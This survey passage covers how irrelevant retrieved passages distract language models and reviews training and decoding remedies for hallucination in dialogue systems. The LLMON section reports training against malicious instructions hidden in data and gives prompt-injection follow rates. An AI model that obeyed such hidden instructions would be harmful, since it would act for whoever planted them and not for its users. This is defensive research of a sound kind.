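Many search programs convert the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Closeness mainly reflects a shared subject, so a passage can be very close without containing the answer. For example, if the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, a sentence giving his son Robert's date of birth has a vector close to the question's. Researchers call such a passage a hard distractor, and an unrelated passage a random distractor.

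Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage p distracts a model that has to answer a question q. They told the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer, and defined the distracting effect as

DE(q, p) = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE" given q and p.

If the model declines with probability 0.3, the distracting effect is 0.7. A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also produces a high value, so Amiraz and colleagues use the measure only to compare passages for the same question. The values correlated strongly across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

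Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results more carefully, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both the search and the reranker rank highly must closely resemble an answer. Better search therefore probably returns fewer distractors, but the ones it does return are more misleading.

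In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) compared answers from Falcon3-10B with and without retrieved passages. Retrieval raised the average quality score on all three of their question collections, but on HotpotQA it lowered the score for over 30% of questions. Many of these losses were probably slight, because the scores are continuous and most of the changes were close to zero.

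### How much distractors lower accuracy

Irrelevant passages greatly reduced the accuracy of older models. In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, 500 questions with different mixtures of gold and irrelevant passages. With three gold passages, it answered 51.4% correctly when two irrelevant ones were added and 41.8% when seven were. With one gold passage among nine irrelevant ones, it answered at most 26.6% correctly, little better than the 23.6% it managed without any passages. With only irrelevant passages, its accuracy was 8.0%, so the distractors also kept the model from using what it remembered.

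A model can fall back on its memory only if it has learned the answer. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could check this in *NanoKnow* because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining data are public. They tested a 1.9-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers appear in those data, using the best-matching documents that did not contain the answer as distractors. The table shows the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, when the answer passage came before the distractors.

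| Passages in the prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| One distractor | 19.4 |
| Answer passage | 49.2 |
| Answer passage and one distractor | 44.7 |
| Answer passage and four distractors | 37.8 |

Adding four distractor passages removed more than 40% of the benefit of the answer passage. The model did best when the answer passage came right before the question and worst when it was between distractors.

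Other experiments suggest that position matters less than the number of distractors. In the test by Dai and colleagues, adding nine irrelevant passages lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while moving the gold passage changed it by only about 4. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) tested an older model, Flan-T5-XL, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. It answered 55.7% correctly with the relevant passages at the end, 54.5% at the beginning and 53.9% in the middle. Adding one distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on questions needing two passages and by about 14% on those needing three or four.

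Unlike these experiments, *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and random distractors of similar length, using newer models and whole documents. It paired each of 270 questions with the document that answers it, then added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The hard distractors were on the same topic but did not contain the answer. The random distractors were hard distractors from other questions, so the two kinds were similar in length and style.

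| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini (% correct) | gemini-3.5-flash (% correct) | grok-4.3 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 2 hard | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Source and 4 hard | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

With gpt-5-mini, hard distractors lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The prompts with hard distractors were slightly longer, which may explain part of the gap. Grok-4.3 clearly lost accuracy only with four hard distractors, and gemini-3.5-flash lost almost none.

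These losses are much smaller than those of the older models. Even gpt-5-mini's drop with four hard distractors is only 15 of the 270 questions. The results do not show how much the models hallucinated, because the scoring counts "Not answerable" as wrong. A model that declines to answer because several documents look alike scores the same as one that answers from the wrong document.

### Whether reasoning helps

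A model that works through its evidence before answering might identify irrelevant passages. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*, tested this with Search-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to alternate between reasoning and searching. They compared it with their own system, TRIO, which uses three separately trained models. One writes search queries, one judges whether the results are sufficient, and one answers. They also included DRAG, in which models without special training debate the evidence.

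To add noise, the researchers replaced one or three of the search program's top five passages with passages it had ranked around 1,000th. The table shows exact-match scores (the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer) on two sets of multi-step questions.

| System | MuSiQue: none replaced | One replaced | Three replaced | Bamboogle: none replaced | One replaced | Three replaced |
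|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| TRIO-8B | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| DRAG | 11.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning does not guarantee robustness to noise. The Bamboogle scores support this, since Search-R1 lost more than half its accuracy after one replacement. Its score of 1.4 on MuSiQue is less reliable, because its loss there after one replacement was small. The 1.4 could be a misprint for 14.4, which would put Search-R1 slightly above TRIO in that condition.

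The test also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the systems differ in many other ways and replacing a passage may remove evidence that the model needed. The replacements were closer to random distractors than to hard ones, since a passage ranked around 1,000th rarely resembles an answer. DRAG, which had no special training, lost the smallest share of its accuracy, but it started from a much lower score.

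### Mixing gold and distractor documents in training

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) is an early training recipe for models that will answer questions about a fixed collection, such as medical papers or software manuals. Each training question comes with several documents, which include the gold document in some examples and are all distractors in the rest. In both cases, the target is a worked answer that quotes the gold document before reaching its conclusion. When the test supplied several documents, models trained this way often did better than models trained on gold documents alone.

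RAFT combines two of the four designs for using negative knowledge, selection and ignoring the source. When the gold document is missing from the input, the target still quotes it, so the model can only memorize the quotation. Memorizing may be useful if users will ask about the same collection, but it works against faithfulness in a dialogue system.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions paired with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, always with the correct answer as the target. About 1,000 examples were enough to make a model robust to irrelevant passages while keeping it accurate with relevant ones. This method also trains the model to answer from memory when the passage is useless.

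In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) used different training targets for irrelevant and false passages. If a passage was irrelevant, the target was the answer the model already gave from memory. If it was relevant but altered to give a false answer, the target was that false answer. The model therefore learned to follow any passage that addressed the question and to ignore the others. Using the model's own answer as the target has the advantage over RAFT of not training the model to state facts it has never learned. But that answer may be wrong, and the supplied text does not support it.

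### Training on hard distractors

If top-ranked irrelevant passages do the most harm, they should also be the most useful in training. Ordinary search doesn't always find them, particularly when only one document in a collection covers the subject, so Amiraz and colleagues developed other ways to get them.

One is a search that looks for passages related to the question but not to its answer. It subtracts the answer's vector from the question's vector, so the score of a passage becomes

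score = similarity to the question − λ × similarity to the answer.

λ sets how strongly the search penalizes similarity to the answer, and a value of 1 worked best. With that value, if the question is when Nintendo was founded, a passage with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.8 to the answer scores 0.1. A passage about Nintendo's consoles, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2, scores 0.5 and ranks higher. The method requires the correct answer, so it can produce training data but can't filter passages for a live system.

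They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write four kinds of distractor. For the Nintendo question, these might be:

- a fact on a related topic, such as the date of Nintendo's first console;
- a hypothetical situation in which the founding date would be different;
- a wrong date in a denial, such as "It is a common misconception that Nintendo was founded in 1985";
- a wrong date in a guess, such as "Nintendo may have been founded in 1902".

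The last two kinds are especially relevant to faithfulness. A model that picks out the date and ignores the words around it will contradict the denial or state a possibility as fact.

The researchers excluded passages that contained the correct answer or that an NLI model judged to imply it. For some questions, combining the methods produced passages that were much more distracting than those from any single method. Fine-tuning on these passages raised answer accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on a similar set from standard retrieval. Since both sets contained retrieved passages, this gain shows the added value of harder distractors, not the full effect of distractor training.

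Ren and colleagues rely on the noise that search itself produces. They trained TRIO's answering model on 18,380 examples with different numbers of queries and passages, first using the top three passages for each query and later the top five. Training was by reinforcement learning. In its first stage, the reward was

exact match + α × precision − 1 if the answer is too long,

where exact match is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise, precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the correct answer, and α is a weight. When the researchers replaced the trained answering model with the original Llama 3.1, the exact-match score fell from 49.6% to 28.0% on Bamboogle and from 18.6% to 10.5% on MuSiQue. Part of this gain may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, since the reward favours them directly.

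### Marking which text to use

In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) used distractors to teach a model which parts of its prompt to act on. LLMON is a prompt format that gives every instruction and piece of data its own label. A separate block specifies which instruction to carry out and which data to use.

The researchers made 133,000 variants of 67,000 ordinary examples. Each variant kept the original target output but added up to three competing instructions and up to three pieces of irrelevant data, all drawn from other examples. These variants made up 3% of the 4.4 million training examples. Another 130,000 examples contained a malicious instruction hidden in the data, and the target output did not follow it.

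The main test measured how often models followed such hidden instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on LLMON followed them in 0.02% of cases on one benchmark and 3.1% on another, compared with 96.3% and 52.8% for a model trained on ordinary chat prompts. The LLMON model's average over six categories of general ability fell from 74.2 to 72.8, and its mathematics score fell from 84.1 to 79.6. The 3-billion-parameter model was similarly resistant to hidden instructions, and its average ability did not change.

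Shbita and colleagues also examined the models' attention, which indicates how heavily a model weights each part of the prompt. In one of the later layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, distractors received 6% of the attention, compared with 35% in the ordinary model. The researchers caution that attention is an imperfect guide to which information a model uses.

The experiment changed the prompt format, the distractor variants and the hidden-instruction examples together, so it can't show how much the distractors contributed. Resistance to hidden instructions is also different from faithfulness, because a model can ignore a command in a document and still add facts that the document does not contain. The format also requires another part of the system to identify the right data, and a search that returns five plausible passages has not done that. The confidence score in K2R, the two-stage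 Wikipedia system, had a similar limitation.

### Whether strong models still need the training

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods across weaker and stronger models and concluded that complex methods help far less as models improve. They fine-tuned each model on questions paired with different kinds of document, then tested it with the top five search results. The table gives average exact-match scores over four question collections for a 2023 chat model and a 2024 one.

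| Training | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Gold document | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Random choice among the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Mixture from Yoran and colleagues | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Document from another question's results | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Penalty on the gap between best and worst documents (RAAT) | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Penalty on variation between documents (IRM) | 46.7 | 46.9 |

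RAAT and IRM change the training loss as well as the documents. RAAT penalizes a model for doing much better with its best documents than with its worst, and IRM penalizes variation in performance across different retrieval conditions. Both are meant to make the answer depend less on retrieval quality.

The results support the conclusion for these penalties. Compared with training on gold documents, IRM raised the score by 7.4 points for Llama-2 but by only 0.9 for Llama-3, and RAAT lowered Llama-3's score. The gains from plain training on imperfect documents were not smaller for Llama-3. Training on documents chosen randomly from the search results raised the score over gold documents by 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 2.3 for Llama-3, and the mixture from Yoran and colleagues raised it by 1.4 and 1.8.

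Ding and colleagues illustrate the decline with TriviaQA, one of their four collections, where the best of four ways of choosing documents beat the worst by 14.65% for Llama-2 and 4.36% for Llama-3. The averages over all four collections do not show this decline. Their experiment with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters also suggests that larger models benefit more from imperfect documents. On HotpotQA, gold documents worked better for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and randomly chosen search results worked better for larger ones.

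Every kind of fine-tuning raised Llama-2's exact-match score from 2.2% to about 40%, but this increase overstates the overall benefit of training. Exact match can reject a correct answer written as a full sentence, so most of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words, not from resisting noise.

The finding that random documents are good enough also needs qualification, because Ding and colleagues drew their "random" documents from the search results for the same question. Some of these contain the answer, and many of the rest are hard distractors. Documents from another question's results are closer to what other researchers call random, and they gave worse results. For Llama-3 they were no better than gold documents and 2.4 points worse than a random choice among the question's own results. This agrees with the advantage that Amiraz and colleagues found for harder distractors,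 and with the results from MUDDLE, in which gpt-5-mini already handled unrelated documents well and so had little to learn from them.

Newer models differ in how much they could still gain from training with distractors. With four hard distractors, Luo and colleagues measured a loss of 5.6 points for gpt-5-mini, 6.2 for grok-4.3 and 0.7 for gemini-3.5-flash. Perfect resistance to distractors could recover at most these losses in their test. A loss of about 6 points may still justify the training, but there would be almost nothing to correct in a model like gemini-3.5-flash.

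### When the distractor is a user's turn

In conversation, the irrelevant text may come from the user. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to stay within an assigned task, such as booking a flight, when the user raises something else. Language models wrote 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel, and five off-topic user turns for each conversation. The target reply to an off-topic turn was a fixed one-sentence apology saying that the chatbot could only answer questions related to the scenario.

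The test conversations were about banking, which did not appear in training. GPT-4 wrote some of the off-topic turns, and two experts wrote another 100 that were harder. The table shows how often each model declined off-topic turns and how often it answered ordinary ones.

| Model | Declined GPT-4's off-topic turns (%) | Declined experts' off-topic turns (%) | Answered ordinary turns in the expert test (%) |
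|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74.0 | 52.5 | 99.7 |
| 43-billion-parameter model, before training | 22.9 | 10.1 | 99.1 |
| The same, trained on GPT-4's conversations | 99.2 | 74.7 | 99.5 |
| The same, trained on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | – | 16.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on Mixtral's conversations | – | 81.0 | 99.5 |

Training produced a large improvement and usually did little harm on ordinary turns. The exception is the larger model trained on Mixtral's conversations, which wrongly declined 3.3% of ordinary turns, up from 0.9% before training. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the improvement because it was based on phrases from the standard apology. A chatbot that steered the user back to the task in other words could be marked as failing, although its instructions did ask for the standard reply.

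The experts' off-topic turns were harder because they stayed closer to the conversation. After a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is obviously off topic, but a question about beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. Two-thirds of GPT-4's off-topic turns left the permitted subject, compared with one-third of the experts'. The model trained on GPT-4's turns declined almost all turns written by GPT-4 but only three-quarters of those written by the experts, so training on easy distractors transferred only partly to hard ones.

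The training did not reduce models' general helpfulness. When Sreedhar and colleagues added their conversations to the ordinary training data of a 15-billion-parameter model, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, rose from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10.

### From questions to conversation

A dialogue system has to treat an irrelevant user turn differently from an irrelevant passage. Declining may be right when the user leaves the task, but when a search returns a useless passage, the user has done nothing unusual and still expects a reply. A model that learned to apologize whenever it saw irrelevant text would fail if one of its five passages was off topic, even if another contained the answer. The stock evasions in ACK-DEF carry a similar risk. A better target response would use the relevant passage if there is one, and otherwise continue the conversation without inventing facts.

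Distractors are also harder to identify in dialogue. Amiraz and colleagues could exclude any passage that contained or implied the known answer, but an open-ended remark such as "I've always liked Nintendo" has no single answer. Passages about playing cards, consoles or the company's founding could all support a good reply. If training treats every passage except the one the human speaker chose as a distractor, it will teach the model to reject useful knowledge.

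The scores don't transfer directly either. Like those of the knowledge-conflict tests, they are based only on short answers, and TRIO's reward even penalizes long answers, so the scores barely reflect unsupported additions. The accuracy gains from distractor training are therefore evidence that models learn to find the right source, but not that they say only what it supports.

Conversations also produce distractors when the system leaves used passages in the prompt, where they accumulate as the user moves on to related subjects. These passages closely resemble hard distractors. Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. Leftover passages would make good training material, since they match the errors a dialogue system will face and require no extra search. They would still need checking, because a passage from an earlier turn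 sometimes answers a later question.

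## Remedies that use no distractor knowledge

Training on distractors mainly helps a model find the right passage. Several other remedies aim to stop the model from adding claims that the passage doesn't support, or from inventing facts in general, without deliberately training it on irrelevant passages. Many of them have the side effect of making the model repeat the passage, since that is the surest way to state only what the passage supports.

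### Retrieval

Shuster and colleagues connected BART to a search over all of Wikipedia, trained it on Wizard of Wikipedia, and compared several ways of using the retrieved passages. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole reply under each passage z and averages the results, giving more weight to passages that match the conversation better:

p(u | H) = Σ p(z | H) × p(u | H, z)

RAG-Token averages over the passages again at every word. In FiD-RAG, the part of the model that writes the reply can use all the passages at once.

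RAG-Token averages over the passages at every word, which makes it easier to mix up facts. Suppose the search returns the Nintendo sentence and the Sega sentence with equal weight, and the model only has to choose a company and then a year. Given either passage, it picks that passage's company and year with probability 0.9 each. RAG-Sequence then gives the false combination "Nintendo, 1960" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

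Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies per system on unseen topics.

| System | Passages retrieved | Contains a factual error (%) | Engaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 0 | 68.2 | 85.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0 | 77.4 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5 | 81.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8 | 81.4 |

Every version with retrieval cut errors by at least two-thirds, and FiD-RAG with five passages cut them by nearly nine-tenths. Retrieving 25 passages instead of five more than doubled FiD-RAG's error rate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The extra passages match the conversation less well, so more of them probably act as distractors. Standard scores can hide this problem. With 25 passages, RAG-Token had lower perplexity and more word overlap with the human replies, but its knowledge F1 fell.

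These figures measure truth rather than faithfulness, so a response that adds a true fact absent from the retrieved text would still pass. Without retrieval, BART generated a claim that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams, while the retrieval systems gave the correct year, 1977. The retrieval systems were trained on whatever the search returned, so their training included some irrelevant passages, although none were added deliberately.

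All the retrieval systems in the table were less engaging than BART alone. Shuster and colleagues attribute the drop to some models relying too heavily on the retrieved text.

### Control tokens and weighted losses

Retrieval leaves the flawed training replies unchanged. Rashkin and colleagues also kept them, but labelled each one with three control tokens. These record whether the reply avoids the first person, whether its word overlap with the gold sentence is high, medium or low, and whether an NLI classifier predicts that the gold sentence implies the reply. The model receives the tokens, c, in front of its input, so it learns p(u | H, K, c). When it generates replies, c is always set to the most faithful values. Control tokens work similarly to K2R's confidence scores, but they describe genuine replies and require no wrong knowledge.

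Three people rated each of 100 replies per model on scales from 1 to 5. Control tokens raised T5's faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 and its objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, but lowered its relevance to the conversation from 4.84 to 4.66. Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, which generates up to ten replies, stopping when one passes the same three checks. Resampling alone raised faithfulness to only 4.14. Using it with control tokens gave a faithfulness of 4.42 and brought relevance back up to 4.82.

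Tests of single tokens suggest that personal remarks were a large part of the problem. Without tokens, the classifier rated 44.4% of T5's replies on validation conversations as supported. This rose to 65.1% with only the token that discourages the first person, and to 89.4% with all three tokens. Training on the filtered data described earlier did at least as well by this measure (91.9% against 89.0% for the tokens on familiar test topics). The advantage of tokens is that one model can still produce other styles when they suit the conversation.

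The tokens also increased copying. The share of T5's words that came from the gold sentence rose from 64.0% to 84.3%. In one conversation, a user asks when a chemist made Chanel's first perfume. Ordinary T5 answers that it was in the 1920s, while the version with tokens copies a whole sentence about flappers and the spirit of the decade. The linguists' audit found the same copying problem in GPT-2 with control tokens.

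Copying does not always prevent contradiction either. In one example, a user asks whether George Foreman invented the grill named after him, and the passage names Michael Boehm as the grill's creator. GPT-2 with control tokens wrongly answers "yes" and then gives Boehm's name, even though nearly every word of the reply has a source.

A related approach changes how much each word counts in the training loss:

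L = −Σ vⱼ log p(wⱼ | H, K, w₁ … wⱼ₋₁)

The weight vⱼ is higher for words closely connected to the knowledge. Its effect is easiest to see by weighting whole replies instead of words. In the earlier example, people strayed from the passage in 62% of replies, and the loss was lowest when the model did the same. If those replies counted only a fifth as much as the others, the loss would be lowest when the model strayed in 0.62 × 0.2 / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38), or about 25%, of its replies.

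Deng and colleagues proposed focus learning, a method of this kind, in 2023. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) places it among methods that improve faithfulness but neglect natural expression or even make it worse. Focus learning could plausibly make expression less natural, because giving the passage's words more weight rewards the model more for reproducing them. Weighting also doesn't directly penalize a wrong word.

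### Subtracting a model that hallucinates

*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes a way to edit a dialogue model after training. The researchers first train a copy of the model on hallucinated replies. The change in the copy's weights, τ, should represent what it learned about hallucinating. A simple method called task arithmetic subtracts a multiple of this change from the dialogue model's weights θ:

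θ′ = θ − λτ

If a weight is 0.50 in the dialogue model and training on hallucinations would raise it by 0.08, subtracting half of that increase (λ = 0.5) lowers the weight to 0.46.

Task arithmetic uses the same λ for every weight, although some weights probably contribute more to hallucination than others. Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) therefore estimates each weight's importance:

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(u | H, K) / ∂θᵢ )²

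The value is high if a small change in the weight would greatly change the model's predictions. EWR calculates it for both ordinary dialogue and hallucination. It largely preserves weights that matter for dialogue and makes larger changes to those that matter mainly for hallucination.

Three graduate students rated replies by several versions of Flan-T5, an instruction-trained T5, on Wizard of Wikipedia. All versions received the gold sentence. Quark, one of the methods in the table, repeatedly samples the model's replies, labels their quality with control tokens and trains the model on them.

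| Method | Fully supported (%) | Paraphrased rather than copied (%) | Cooperativeness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 19 | 1.74 |
| Control tokens | 85.5 | 12 | 1.58 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8 | 16 | 1.58 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 96.8 | 8 | 1.50 |
| Quark | 93.1 | 5 | 1.51 |
| EWR with a paraphrasing model added | 75.1 | 25 | 1.62 |

Control tokens and EWR together nearly eliminated unsupported statements, but only 8% of the replies substantially paraphrased the passage. Copying was already common with ordinary training, and the remedies increased it. They also made replies less cooperative.

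To reduce copying, the researchers trained another copy of the model on replies that used many of the passage's words but few long runs of them, then added that copy's weight changes to the model. This version paraphrased more than ordinary Flan-T5, but its small gain in faithfulness could have been due to chance. Its lack of control tokens may explain much of the gap between it and the best version. As measured automatically by FaithDial's critic, EWR alone lowered the hallucination rate from 24.3% to 18.1%, control tokens alone to 10.3%, and the two together to 5.7%.

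EWR does use distractor knowledge on some datasets. For Wizard of Wikipedia, the hallucinated replies came from FaithDial's human labels. No such labels existed for DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations based on lists of frequently asked questions, so the researchers paired genuine replies with passages from randomly chosen conversations. Training on these pairs taught the copy to ignore its source. They found that this worked about as well as human labels. On DSTC9, control tokens and EWR raised the share of fully supported replies from 89.7% to 98.0%, while the share that paraphrased the source fell from 71% to 36%.

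### An indirect comparison with distractor training

None of these studies compares its method with a dialogue model trained in the usual way on distractor or corrupted knowledge. The nearest comparison is with ACK-DEF, which pairs garbled passages with hedged replies, because Sun and colleagues also had people judge replies on Wizard of Wikipedia. ACK-DEF made no clear difference with unaltered passages, while control tokens and EWR lowered the share of replies not fully supported from 27.7% to 3.2%.

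The models and judging standards differed between studies, but the changes within each study suggest that these remedies reduce hallucination much more than ACK-DEF does when the supplied knowledge is correct. ACK-DEF may work better when the knowledge is false. It made a model repeat fewer falsehoods, while the tests of control tokens and EWR used only gold knowledge. A model that copies its passage more closely will probably also repeat more of the passage's errors.

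### Contrasting two outputs during decoding

Decoding is the step in which a program turns the model's probabilities into words. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model twice for each word, once with the supplied knowledge and once without it, and favours words that the knowledge makes more probable. Yang and colleagues propose a variant called CoDe. Leaving out the words already written, both methods start from a score of the form

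p(w | H) × [ p(w | H, K) / p(w | H) ]^α

With α = 1, this is the model's ordinary probability given the knowledge. CAD sets α above 1, which strengthens the effect of the knowledge, while CoDe sets it below 1 so that the reply keeps more of the phrasing the model would use without the knowledge.

Suppose the passage gives 1889 as the year Nintendo was founded. With the passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1889" and 0.4 to "1985"; from memory alone, it assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. An α of 1.5 raises the probability of "1889" from 0.6 to 0.79, while an α of 0.7 lowers it to 0.47, making the wrong date more probable.

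CoDe recalculates α at each word. It raises α when the two outputs disagree and when the model is more confident with the passage than without it. In the Nintendo example, the model is more confident without the passage, and CoDe's formula gives an α of about 0.7. To protect faithfulness, CoDe therefore also reranks the leading candidates, favouring words that the model represents similarly to words in the passage or that draw heavily on the passage through the model's attention. Without this step, the share of Llama-2-7B's replies judged faithful fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, slightly below the 86.9% for ordinary decoding.

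The table shows results on FaithDial. A language model judged faithfulness. "Ordinary" means always choosing the most probable word. The paraphrasing score is higher when a reply uses the passage's words without copying long runs of them.

| Model | Faithful, ordinary (%) | Faithful, CAD (%) | Faithful, CoDe (%) | Paraphrasing, ordinary | Paraphrasing, CAD | Paraphrasing, CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
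| Llama-2-7B | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 34.2 | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 90.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 37.6 | 31.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.9 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 39.6 |

CAD increased copying in every model. CoDe was at least as faithful as CAD and copied about as much as ordinary decoding. Five annotators compared replies to 200 test inputs and preferred CoDe to CAD for both faithfulness and creativity, choosing it for creativity 5.5 times as often as the reverse. CoDe's gain over ordinary decoding was 3.9 points for Llama-2-7B but 0.7 for Qwen-2.5-14B, which is too small to mean much when an automatic judge does the scoring.

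Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, instead subtract the output of an additional run that keeps the knowledge passage and the user's latest message but omits the rest of the conversation. Words that the passage would prompt in any conversation lose probability, which should suppress irrelevant parts of the passage. The weight of the subtraction shrinks by 70% with each word, so it mainly affects the start of the reply.

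On the Chinese dataset KdConv, this reduced the share of replies with false information from 39.0% to 17.3% for GLM, a language model with 10 billion parameters. Factual replies rose from 46.1% to 61.7%. Generic replies stayed at about 20%, so the improvement did not come from giving more of them. The effect was smaller in live conversations, where the hallucination score fell from 0.226 to 0.191. Like Shuster and colleagues, Yu and colleagues measured truth rather than faithfulness. Their method addresses the same problem as distractor training, but they did not compare it with GLM-Dialog, which was trained on distractors. They also did not measure copying, though penalizing words that the passage would prompt anyway might reduce it.

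### Preference training on synthetic errors

Preference training gives a model two outputs for the same input and trains it to favour one of them. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) creates the worse output automatically and leaves the source text intact. It first fine-tunes a model on half of the training data. This model then writes a new output for each example in the other half, but each word has a probability α of coming from the original model instead, which has no access to the source. The result is fluent and roughly on the subject, but contains additions and contradictions.

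Let y be the human output, y⁻ the synthetic one and p₀ the model before preference training. The loss is

−log σ( β log [ p(y | K) / p₀(y | K) ] − β log [ p(y⁻ | K) / p₀(y⁻ | K) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 1, it falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the human output and halves that of the synthetic one.

The errors have to be plausible. When α was too low, the two outputs were so similar that training damaged the model and made it repeat itself. When α was too high, the model could already tell them apart and learned little. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 worked best. Amiraz and colleagues similarly found that harder distractor passages gave better training.

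Duong and colleagues tested SCOPE on summarizing text and describing tables, not on conversations with supplied knowledge. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, it raised Llama-2-7B's AlignScore, an automatic faithfulness score, from 56.3 to 65.1, while CAD reached 57.6. In a small human test with 125 table descriptions, annotators found SCOPE's version more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, with ties in the rest.

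The news summaries also became less like the human ones. Their score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out irrelevant content. It may also have copied more from the articles, which would lower the score because the human summaries in this collection reword the articles heavily, but the main results include no measure of copying.

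Applying SCOPE to dialogue would require better training replies than those in Wizard of Wikipedia. The method always treats the human output as the preferred one, but most human replies in that dataset contain unsupported material, so preference training would reward some of the additions it is supposed to discourage. FaithDial's edited replies would be more suitable.

### Citations and a reported rate of zero

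Citations let a user check a reply against its source. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to cite numbered passages in their replies. The training data combine Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial and DSTC9 with machine translations into Hindi. The paper's subtitle includes the claim that hallucination was reduced "to zero", and Pandya reports a rate of 0.0% for the two smaller Flan-T5 models after training on the English conversations.

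The rate is an automatic score, and the study included no human evaluation. Flan-T5-Base already had a rate of 0.5% before training, so training could barely lower it. After training, the same model's English replies scored only 0.12 out of 1 on the paper's other measure of support, an NLI-based score for factual consistency. Such a low score would be strange if the replies contained no unsupported statements.

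Llama-3.2-1B also has a reported rate of 0.0% in English, although it no longer cited any passages. Pandya attributes the rate to the model avoiding specific claims. But in one of the three English examples in the appendix, a restaurant booking, the model gives the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A instead of ENOALFAV.

Another possible explanation is the reward function in the last stage of training. Its hallucination penalty applies when a reply cites a passage number that does not exist, so a model can avoid it by never citing anything or by always citing the first passage. If the reported hallucination rate counts the same error, a rate of zero is easy to reach and is no evidence about unsupported statements. This is a conjecture, since the paper describes the rate as NLI-based, but it would account for all of these results.

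High citation scores are also easy to get. Flan-T5-Base had a citation F1 of 0.960 in English before training, when its replies shared almost no word sequences with the expected ones. Pandya therefore ran a more informative test, removing the cited passage and checking whether the citation disappeared. The citation disappeared in 89% of cases for the trained Flan-T5-Base and 91% for Flan-T5-Large, but in none for Mistral-7B, so Mistral's citations did not depend on the passages they named. Gemma-2-2B also scored zero, but it produced no citations on the test examples.

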